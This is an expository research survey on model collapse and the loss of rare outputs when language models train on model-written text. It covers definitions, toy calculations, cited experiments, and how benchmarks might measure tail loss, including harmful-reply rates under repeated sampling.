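# Loss of output diversity and rare behaviours in models trained on model output: how to measure it as an alignment problem

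## Recursive training, distribution tails and distributional alignment

Recursive training means training a model on data that includes the output of earlier models, over one or more rounds. Language models are now trained this way to some degree, because the web contains model-written text and developers use models to write training examples. Content that was rare in the original human data, such as a minority opinion or a language with few speakers, can become rarer or disappear in the resulting models' output.

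Suppose a survey question has four possible answers, and 55% of people chose the first, 30% the second, 12% the third and 3% the fourth. A researcher then asks a language model the same question 100 times. The model gives the first answer 99 times and the second once.

A language model computes probabilities for the text that could come next and draws from them, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The probabilities of all the possible replies to a prompt form the model's output distribution, which here is roughly 99/1/0/0. The tail of a distribution is its low-probability part, which contains real but rare content or behaviour. Among the people surveyed, the fourth answer clearly belongs to the tail, though where a tail begins is a matter of choice. The model never gives that answer. It also never gives the third answer, which about one person in eight chose.

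The mode is the most common value in a dataset. Mode collapse occurs when a model's answers concentrate on one or a few options, whatever the cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures it by the chance that two answers match. In the example, the answers of two people picked at random match about 41% of the time (0.55² + 0.30² + 0.12² + 0.03²), while two answers from the model match 98% of the time. Three of the paper's four models showed mode collapse on all three of its opinion surveys before the researchers fine-tuned them on human answers.

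The 99 in 100 figure is invented, but real models come close to it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o short descriptions of imaginary respondents and asked each respondent the same survey question 50 times. For 80% of respondent-question pairs, the model gave the same answer in more than 90% of its calls. Some of that repetition is appropriate, since a real person would also be fairly consistent. But pooling the answers of 100 different imaginary respondents still did not reproduce the spread of human answers. The model could still describe a distribution that it failed to sample from. When asked to choose option A 70% of the time and option B 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls, although it wrote 70 and 30 when asked to write the distribution down.

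Distributional alignment is how closely a model's spread of answers matches the spread in a stated human population, called the reference distribution. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) defines the task as taking a survey question and, optionally, a demographic group, and producing a distribution over the answers that matches how that population responded. The choice of population matters because a model can closely match the answers of one country and differ greatly from those of another. More variety does not always improve alignment. If 3% of the public chose one of four answers, a model that gave each answer 25% of the time would be more varied than the public but would produce that answer about eight times too often.

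Within-model diversity is the variation among one model's answers to a prompt, and between-model diversity is the variation among different models' answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares one-word answers from 105 models, reports the two separately. Within-model diversity can be low while between-model diversity is high. For example, if ten models each always gave the same answer to a prompt, but no two models gave the same one, someone who consulted all ten would get ten different answers.

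### From base model to assistant

Developers build a chat assistant in stages, and any stage can change the output distribution. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been tuned to act as an assistant. It may follow a question with an answer or with another question.

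Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on requests paired with good replies, so that it learns to produce similar replies. Another model often writes the example replies.

Preference tuning then trains the model towards answers that people prefer or that a reward model scores highly. A reward model is a second model that predicts which answers people would choose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes the assistant more likely to give replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model.

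*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training sequence for a family of models whose data the Allen Institute for AI has released. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It is followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens and an extension that accustoms the model to long documents. The assistant versions then go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The midtraining data already includes example instructions and step-by-step reasoning traces to prepare the model for later tuning, so a base model can no longer be assumed to have read only human writing. Base models are also imperfect samplers. Jang and colleagues found that they reproduced requested distributions better than their tuned versions did, but still failed on the harder cases.

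### How model output enters training data

Model-written text can enter pretraining data without developers choosing to include it, because they collect web pages and a growing share of those pages contains such text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that share from 5.1 million pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and correct for errors in the software that detects AI writing. They put it near zero before 2022 and at about 24% in August 2026, with growth of roughly eight percentage points a year since early 2025. The 24% figure is not an estimate of the synthetic share of any particular model's training data, because it includes pages that a model only edited and counts pages rather than the text that developers keep after filtering. The share also varies by type of site, from 11.6% on the best-connected sites to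 27.5% on small-business and personal sites at the edge of the web. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a base model trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose. DeepSeek nevertheless found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

In distillation, a developer deliberately trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. According to *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, laboratories now put reasoning traces from models such as DeepSeek's R1 into pretraining, which amounts to distillation with little control beyond the initial question. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused China-based companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies put the traffic at billions of tokens across millions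 of exchanges, the news site CyberScoop reported.

Laboratories also make synthetic data with their own models. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the developers of this programming model had a larger Qwen model read Common Crawl pages and write several question-and-answer pairs about each, with the option to skip poor pages. They also tried having pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, but restricted this method after invented references appeared in the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training sources, but gives no amount. Developers commonly disclose little about such data. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports that synthetic data is central to the reinforcement learning of several leading agent models, and that their makers release neither the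 data nor a detailed account of how they produced it. An outsider who finds that one of these models has a narrow output distribution therefore usually cannot check what data it was trained on.

Synthetic data can lose diversity in a single round of generation, before any model trains on it. The PleIAs researchers built a training corpus of almost 80 billion tokens from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. When they prompted one large model for questions, the questions fell into a narrow range of phrasings and formats, even though the researchers rotated the instructions. They switched to a model tuned to write questions and chose the type, difficulty, language and style of each question at random in fixed proportions, so that variety no longer depended on which features the model tended to vary.

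### Model collapse and its eight definitions

A generation is one round of recursive training. Counting releases, the published versions of a product, does not give the number of generations, because a single release may have learned from the output of many earlier models. The effect of several generations depends heavily on what developers do with the older data. Under replacement, they discard it and train each generation only on the latest model's output. Under accumulation, they train each generation on the original human data and all the synthetic data so far. The sampling method also matters. Sharpening means generating synthetic data in a way that favours outputs that were already likely, for example by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) points out that sharpening prunes rare material from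 the synthetic text used to train the next generation.

Model collapse is the usual name for degradation over generations of recursive training. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and a late form. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. In the survey example, early collapse would remove the 3% answer and perhaps then the 12% answer, while the two popular answers still looked normal. Late collapse would leave almost only one answer. That result would be hard to distinguish from the mode collapse in the opening example, but mode collapse describes the state of a model and can have other causes, such as preference tuning.

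Other researchers use "model collapse" to mean other things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Many of the papers stated no definition, and some switched between several. The definitions fall into three families, which concern a model's average error on real data, the shape of the distribution it has learned, and the benefit it gets from additional data.

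Schaeffer and colleagues use a simple linear regression to show that whether a model collapses can depend on how collapse is defined. A researcher fits a line to real data, uses the fitted line plus fresh random noise to generate new data, fits another line, and repeats. Under accumulation, the average error rises with every generation but levels off at π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error. The model has therefore collapsed if collapse means any increase in average error, but not if it means error that grows without limit. The table gives Schaeffer and colleagues' verdict under each definition, for accumulation and for replacement.

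| Definition of model collapse | Family | Collapse under accumulation? | Collapse under replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Average error rises catastrophically | Average error | No | Yes |
| 2. Average error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | Average error | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Average error grows without limit | Average error | No | Yes |
| 4. Variance shrinks towards zero | Shape | No | No |
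| 5. Performance no longer improves with more data at the expected rate | Scaling | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Distinct clusters in the real data vanish or blur together | Shape | No | No |
| 7. Real tail data disappears | Shape | No | No |
| 8. Invented data appears that the real distribution does not support | Shape | No | No |

The replacement column shows that average error can grow without limit while diversity survives. Every round adds fresh noise of the same size, so no variance or tail is lost.

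Researchers have disagreed in print about whether the same result shows collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on synthetic pictures, saw a standard error score double by the fifth generation and then level off, and reported collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) interpreted the levelling-off in the same figure as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. Usage is still unsettled. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field lacks a general definition, and *Context Collapse* (2026) restates the list of eight. Xie and Hu's review uses the term broadly to mean worsening performance. A claim that a model "collapsed" or that a method "prevents collapse" therefore carries little information unless its author specifies whether it refers to average error, variance or tail loss.

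### Why tail loss is an alignment question

In AI research, alignment is the problem of making a model behave as people intend. Most tests of a model report an average, which gives rare cases little weight. Schaeffer and colleagues separate population risk, the expected error over all real data, from tail risk, the expected error on only the improbable part. Suppose 3% of cases are rare, and a model gets 10% of both rare and common cases wrong. Its successor gets 8% of the common cases wrong and 60% of the rare ones. The overall error falls from 10% to about 9.6%, even though the successor fails six times as often on the rare cases.

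Losing rare outputs can mean losing the answers of a minority of people. In the survey example, 15 respondents in 100 chose an answer that the model never gives, yet the model would score almost perfectly on a test that only checked whether it picked the most popular answer. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports this pattern in simulated consumer surveys. Several models tracked how the relative appeal of brands shifted between promotions, with correlations above 0.85, but models' answers tended to vary less than those of human respondents. Schaeffer and colleagues think catastrophic increases in average error are unlikely when data accumulates, but they still expect some of the tail to be lost, with much of the harm falling on particular subgroups. Not every rare output is worth keeping, and developers work hard to remove some of them.

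In other settings the rare cases are dangerous situations. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained language models on clinical text, with each new generation trained only on the output of the one before. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled radiology reports, and the rate of false reassurance, where a report is reassuring despite a life-threatening condition, had tripled to 40%. Hospitals are unlikely to use such strict replacement, so the speed of the decline is a poor guide to what would happen in practice. The failure of the usual measurements is more likely to apply elsewhere. The models became more confident about their own synthetic text as they became worse at predicting real notes. In a run on eye-clinic notes, the terms doctors use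 to tell types of glaucoma apart fell by 78.5%, but the number of distinct words more than tripled, which a simple vocabulary count would record as a gain in diversity.

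## How rare outputs are lost when models train on model output

Recursive training can remove rare content even if every model reproduces its training data perfectly, because each model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's output. Suppose an item, such as an unusual answer, appears in a share q of a model's outputs, and a developer draws n outputs independently to train the next model. The probability that none of them contains the item is (1 − q)^n. With n = 1,000, this probability is 37% if the item appears in one in a thousand outputs, and about 1 in 23,000 if it appears in one in a hundred.

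The chance of losing a rare item depends on nq, the expected number of copies in the sample. The chance that the sample contains no copies is close to e^(−nq), so it is about 5% with three expected copies and less than 1% with five.

Under replacement the loss is permanent. A model that has never seen the item gives it no probability, so no later sample can contain it. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long an item survives when each model simply counts what is in its training data and reproduces those shares. The chance of loss after k generations is close to e^(−λg), where λ is the number of copies in the original data. The number g starts at 1 and shrinks with each generation, with each new value equal to 1 − e^(−g) for the old one. Their formula gives these chances of loss:

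| Copies in the original data | After 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 30 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.6% |

The time to forget an item therefore grows roughly in proportion to how often it first appeared. Total collapse, where only one item remains, takes far longer. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the expected wait is proportional to the number of samples per generation times the entropy (a measure of spread) of the original distribution. They estimate that, with as much text as the web holds, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. That is reassuring about total collapse, but an opinion that appeared only three times in the original data could be lost much sooner.

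Summary measures of diversity can also miss the early losses. In this counting model, the chance that two random outputs differ falls on average by a fraction 1/n per generation. With 1,000 samples per generation, it falls by about 1% in ten generations, by which time an item that started with one copy has probably disappeared. Averaging the item's share over repeated runs hides this loss, because increases in the runs where it survives offset, on average, its disappearance from the others. Evaluators should therefore count the runs in which the item disappeared.

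Unlike models that only count how often each item appears, language models give every possible next token some probability above zero and can generalise from similar sentences to produce one that was not in their training data, so a lost item becomes very improbable rather than impossible. Even so, Suresh and colleagues found that their bounds held closely for n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, when each generation trained on a million generated tokens.

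Shumailov and colleagues use the term "statistical approximation error" for this loss through finite samples, and they identify two other sources of damage. A model may be too simple to represent the real distribution, as when a developer fits one bell curve to data with two peaks. The training procedure may also push a model towards certain solutions, regardless of how much data the model has. Both errors can remove original content and add content that the original data never contained.

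### Shrinking variance and a drifting mean

Many properties of text, such as length or political position, vary along a scale. The standard simple model for these is the Gaussian, or bell curve. In each generation, a researcher fits a Gaussian to n samples by calculating their mean and variance, then draws the next n samples from it. If the variance estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, so the expected variance stays constant.

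The variance nevertheless shrinks towards zero in almost every run. Suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chance. The average factor is 1, but one increase and one decrease together multiply the variance by 0.75. A few runs grow very large and keep the average constant, while the variance in a typical run falls. In the Gaussian case with 100 samples per generation, the typical variance halves in roughly 70 generations. Suresh and colleagues proved that the time to collapse grows about linearly with the number of samples, so large datasets delay it greatly.

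A small loss of spread makes outputs far from the mean much rarer. If the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) falls by 10%, the share of outputs more than three original standard deviations from the mean falls from 0.27% to 0.09%.

Researchers disagree about whether this shrinkage causes most of the damage. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero and that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the distance grows because the estimated mean picks up a new random error in every generation and drifts away from the true mean, rather than because the variance shrinks. After k generations, the expected squared drift is k/n times the original variance, so it grows without limit as k increases.

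That expected value, like the expected variance, does not describe a typical run. As the variance shrinks, the mean moves in smaller steps, and Suresh and colleagues show that it settles at a finite value in every run. The expected drift keeps growing because the variance stays large in a few runs.

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (ICML 2026) reports that drift and shrinking variance contribute equally to the total information lost. Which process does more damage therefore depends partly on how damage is measured. An evaluator would see different effects from each. A drifting mean changes the average answer, making one extreme rarer and the other more common. Shrinking variance removes both extremes and can leave the average answer unchanged.

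### The OPT-125M experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested recursive training on OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the collection into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next generation on these continuations, which formed a synthetic dataset the same size as the original. They repeated this process through generation nine and ran the whole experiment five times.

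Researchers measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text that the models had not trained on. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a value of 34 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125M started at 115 and reached 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When later generations trained on synthetic text alone, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The models got only slightly worse when the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation and trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

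The researchers scored each generation's output with the first model, which was trained on real articles. Over the generations, more of the output was very likely under the first model, which is the expected loss of rare text. But later generations also produced a growing number of sequences that the first model would almost never have produced. In one example, the ninth generation continued a prompt about the architecture of medieval churches with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

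This new tail consists of errors that accumulated over the generations. A test for rare content therefore has to check that the content also occurs in the human data. Penalising repetition did not solve the problem. With a strong penalty, the models avoided repeated phrases by producing worse continuations, and their perplexity was twice that of the original runs.

The experiment is weaker evidence about pure resampling than its fame suggests. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random, so the synthetic data was already skewed towards likely text. But every generation of the model was prompted with the original Wikipedia blocks, which made the test milder. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that perplexity rose at first and then fell back to a plateau. They interpret the result as collapse only in the sense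 that invented content appeared.

### Accumulation

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation. Their theory uses the repeated linear regression described earlier. If E is the error of the first model, the error after k generations is:

- kE under replacement;
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)E under accumulation, which approaches the π²/6 limit given earlier.

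The difference comes from each batch's share of the training data. Under replacement, every generation's random error passes in full to the next, and the errors add up. Under accumulation, the batch from generation k makes up only 1/k of the training data, so its noise moves the fitted line by 1/k as much. Because the error is squared, that batch adds only 1/k² as much error, and the total stays bounded however many generations are trained. After ten generations, the error is ten times E under replacement but only 1.55 times E under accumulation.

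Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone might explain the benefit. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed a variant in which each generation discards all old data but draws a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. The error then grows like the logarithm of k, reaching 2.9 times E after ten generations. This growth is slower than it would be with less synthetic data, but the error stops growing only when the old data is kept.

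They then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table shows the test loss for three of their runs, which is the average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better.

| Model and sampling temperature | First model | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
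| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, temperature 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

With the larger synthetic datasets, the small GPT-2 model's loss at the fourth generation was 2.18, between the results for accumulation and replacement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so the "real" data in these runs was itself model output with a narrow vocabulary. The experiment shows that accumulation preserves a model's fit to its starting data, but that data had a much smaller tail of rare text than human writing has.

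In the discrete case, accumulation keeps the original copies of a rare item in the pool, so a later model can learn the item again even if one generation's output lacked it. This remains true if a developer trains on only a random part of the pool. But the copies make up a smaller share of the pool as it grows, so the model may rarely produce the item.

An experiment with images shows this weaker kind of loss. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress images and generate new ones, on photographs of faces. Under replacement, every generated face eventually looked the same. Under accumulation, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The same model could still accurately reconstruct a photograph of a person with glasses, so it had kept the ability to represent them. A test that supplies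 the rare content in the input would therefore not detect this loss.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied accumulation more generally, for models trained by maximum likelihood estimation. This method chooses the model that makes the training data most probable, as language-model pretraining approximately does. They found that, under standard conditions, every generation stays close to the true distribution even as the share of real data approaches zero. The main conditions are that small changes in a model's parameters cause only small changes in its output distribution, and that each generation produces enough samples. The number of samples needed grows very slowly with the number of generations.

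Barzilai and Shamir also constructed cases where accumulation fails. In one, the first model fits the real data very well but gives a tiny probability to outputs that do not belong there. With some fixed probability, at least one such output enters the second training set. The model family includes distributions with an extremely narrow spike at any such output, and fitting by maximum likelihood yields one of them. The second model is then far from the truth, although half of its training data is real. Barzilai and Shamir call these constructions artificial and doubt that this kind of collapse can occur without such abrupt changes in the output distribution.

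Their positive result does not rule out tail loss. It limits the total difference between the learned and true distributions, but a model that differs by one percentage point in total could have lost every item in a tail that makes up 1% of the data. The result also assumes that developers generate data by sampling from each model's distribution unchanged, which they often do not do.

### Sharpening

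Random errors partly cancel when data accumulates, but sharpening pushes every generation in the same direction. Suppose a question has two answers and 10% of people give the minority answer. Each model learns the shares in its training data exactly, and the developer generates synthetic data at temperature 0.8. Sampling at temperature T raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T, here 1.25, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The odds of the minority answer fall from 1/9 to (1/9)^1.25, or about 0.064, so its share falls from 10% to 6.0%.

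Under replacement, the next model learns 6.0%, and the same operation then applies to that figure. Under accumulation with batches of equal size, the next model learns the average of 10% and 6.0%, or 8.0%. Repeating the calculation gives the following shares:

| Generation | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 6.1% |
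| 4 | 0.47% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 5.0% |

After five generations, the answer has nearly disappeared under replacement, and its share has halved under accumulation. The calculation includes no sampling noise, so larger datasets would not prevent the loss. Under accumulation, the share falls to 3.7% after ten generations and continues towards zero. The π²/6 limit does not apply here because it assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction.

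*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) makes the same distinction for replacement. In one of its examples, each estimate of a mean has a small bias that always points in the same direction and shrinks as the sample grows. To prevent collapse, the number of samples has to grow faster than the square of the generation number, whereas growth slightly faster than linear is enough if the errors are purely random. Low temperature and filters that favour typical examples are two sources of such bias.

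The TinyStories runs at temperature 0.3 show how easily average loss can hide this effect. That temperature sharpens the output distribution far more than 0.8 does, and the models degraded severely under replacement. Under accumulation, the loss at the fourth generation was 1.75, almost the same as at temperature 1.0. The original stories were still in the training data, so the model predicted ordinary stories well. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not report how often rare words or plots appeared in the model's output.

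### Fresh human data and small synthetic shares

A steady supply of new human data sets a lower limit on the minority share. In the two-answer example, if each generation trains on 10% fresh human data and 90% output from the latest model, again sampled at temperature 0.8, the minority share falls to about 1.5% and stays there. With 50% fresh human data, it stays near 6.8%. If the developer does not sharpen, the expected share returns to 10% for any fixed amount of human data.

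*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually reducing the share of real data from one generation to the next fails in the long run. For Gaussian data, a constant share also does better than a declining one that uses the same total amount of real data. These results need not conflict with those on accumulation, where the real share also declines, because accumulation keeps the early synthetic batches, which are still close to the human original. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) shows that a simple statistical language model is certain to collapse when trained on synthetic data alone. When real data is included, whether the model collapses depends on how much synthetic data is used.

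Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, developed a way to forecast the loss of rare outputs without running every generation. They trained many models for one generation each, on datasets containing different numbers of rare examples, and recorded how often each model then produced the rare category. They combined these measurements with the probability of each possible number of rare examples in the next training set to predict the risk of losing the category after six generations. For nine of ten types of model on simple two-dimensional data, the forecasts were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, the error was 16.4 points because that model's behaviour changed from one generation to the next. These models trained on 128 examples at a time, and the method has not been tested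 on a language model.

A stronger objection is that even a trace of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data, with as little as one synthetic example per thousand. Collapse here means a change in the scaling law, the rule that relates a model's error to the amount of data.

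More data averages away random noise but not a constant error in the source. In a simple counting model, if a share s of the data comes from a source that never gives a particular answer, the model learns to give that answer at (1 − s) times its true share, whatever the size of the dataset. If s is one in a thousand, an answer with a true share of 10% falls to 9.99%. Performance does stop improving once the model reaches that share, but the remaining error is tiny. Anyone who objects to small synthetic shares therefore needs to show how large the remaining error is. It can be serious for very rare content. For example, if the one synthetic example in a thousand always repeats the same invented claim, the model produces that claim ten times as often as a true statement whose real share is one in ten thousand.

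The set-up of *Strong Model Collapse* also differs from the recursive training described in this section. Barzilai and Shamir note that the paper considers a single round of training, with a synthetic source that is wrong from the start. Its result applies most directly to a developer who adds output from a model that has already lost part of the tail. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studied that situation. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, it found that no amount of synthetic data alone can restore the original scaling law, but enough real data can.

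### Several models that learn from one another

On the web, many models contribute to the text that later models train on. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* reports an experiment with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. The researchers gave every group the same total amount of data, split equally among its models. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the group's output and split it again for the next round.

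A single model did best at first, because it was trained on all the data instead of a share of it. Over ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest average perplexity. With a larger model and more data, the best group size over ten rounds was sixteen. Replacing 10% of the synthetic data with real text in each round narrowed the gaps between the groups, because it helped the single model most.

One explanation is that models trained on different data make different errors, so each can learn from the others' output. Another is that each model in a large group trains on less synthetic text, so that text does less damage once its quality has fallen. The experiment measured only perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text. It shows that a varied group predicts such text better after many rounds, but it doesn't show whether the group keeps rare content.

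Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, examined which patterns of learning between models lead to collapse. They define collapse as an error far above what the same amount of natural data would give. Whether a model collapses depends on whether its training data can be traced back to a stable source, such as human data or a fixed model trained on human data. In one of their examples, a model that learns only from its own output collapses, and so does a second model that learns from both the first model and a stable source. A third model, which learns only from a model with stable sources, does not collapse even though it never sees human data.

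In distillation, training entirely on a teacher's output does not cause growing error if the teacher remains fixed and reliable. But such a teacher may still never give some minority answers, and no generation of students can learn those answers from it.

### What average loss hides

In the two-answer example, the decline of a rare answer has little effect on average loss. Accumulation halves the minority answer's frequency in five generations, but the model's loss on that question rises only from 0.325 to 0.345. If choices of this kind make up 1% of all tokens, overall loss rises by about 0.0002. The small GPT-2 model's loss fell by 0.07 over four generations of accumulation, several hundred times as much. Falling loss is therefore good evidence that the model as a whole is not collapsing, but almost no evidence about whether it is keeping its rare outputs. A developer could see pretraining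 loss fall with every new model while minority answers became half as common.

In *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), predictive entropy, the spread of probability over a model's possible outputs, began to shrink under recursive training while standard validation metrics were still stable. But entropy doesn't show which content is disappearing, and the invented tail in the OPT-125M experiment shows that a model's unusual outputs may not match the rare content in the original data.

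Counting a rare category directly can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues trained image generators recursively on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories, and added random noise to the synthetic data between generations. After six generations, an automatic classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed images of other items into the bag category and made the real bags less typical. A similar error could occur with text if an evaluator counted every answer that a classifier labels as a minority opinion without checking whether people who hold that opinion would recognise it.

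## Deciding which rare behaviours a benchmark should protect

Before counting rare behaviours, an evaluator has to decide which of them matter. A diversity score falls whether a model stops giving minority opinions or stops giving harmful replies, so a lower score can mean that the model has become worse or better.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

An input tail consists of rare requests a model must handle, such as a description of an unusual medical emergency or a question in a minority dialect. An output tail consists of replies a model rarely gives, even to common requests. Examples include a minority view on a familiar political question and a harmful reply to a request the model nearly always refuses.

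Someone who writes in a minority dialect usually wants the same correct answer as everyone else, so the right reply to a rare input may be a common output. Rare inputs and rare outputs need different tests. An evaluator can test how a model handles rare inputs by collecting rare requests and checking the quality of the replies. To test for rare outputs, the evaluator sends the same request many times and counts how often each kind of reply appears.

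Safety tests mostly vary the requests and look at one or a few replies to each. To measure what this misses, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open safety-trained models. For each request, they first generated one reply by choosing the most probable token at every step, then sampled 10,000 replies.

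| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge decided which replies were harmful, and even a small error rate matters at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. The much lower total for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge made fewer such mistakes, at least on that model's replies.

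### The case for letting tails disappear

Given these results, a developer might welcome a narrower output distribution. For about 72% of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply only when sampled repeatedly. A successor that lost its unlikely replies would lose many of these harmful ones too. It would also be more predictable, since an evaluator could learn almost everything about how it handles a request from a single reply.

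Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to some request 1% of the time. By the two-answer calculation in the previous section, five generations of replacement, again with sampling at temperature 0.8, reduce that rate to less than one in a million.

But the same process makes a harmful reply more common if it is already the most likely one. If the model gives that reply 60% of the time at the start, the share rises to 78% over the same five generations. Sharpening therefore improves safety only where the model's usual behaviour is already safe.

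A reply that is rare for one wording of a request can be common for another. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would reply harmfully about once in eight million tries, but 28% of the time for the worst of the rewordings. A narrow output distribution for the tested wording is therefore little evidence of how the model will respond to untested requests.

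Developers who deliberately remove content provide better evidence that losing it can help. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones.

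The researchers tested the models on biology questions that could stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the test scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare them, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not appear to decline. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining.

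Filtering removed knowledge from the models, but they still used the answer when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing it in the prompt. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text reduced this problem, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

Recursive training can also be used to remove information deliberately, as Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) did with private information in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*. For each answer they wanted the model to forget, they sampled several replies to the question and fine-tuned the model on one of them, chosen by a rule that could, for example, favour replies unlike the original answer. They repeated this until the original answer faded. On three models, the method removed information with less damage to general usefulness than earlier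 methods.

This is the most direct evidence that tail loss can be useful, but the method works because the researchers controlled what was lost. They supplied a list of questions to forget, a rule for preferring some replies, and a separate set of questions and answers to keep. In their simplest mathematical case, each round includes the model's own output and real examples of only a few chosen categories, and the probability of every other category falls to zero. Ordinary recursive training has no list of things to forget, and its only protection is whatever human data the developer happens to keep.

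### Removal by rarity and removal by harm

Recursive training removes content because it is rare, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. It does this whether or not the content is harmful.

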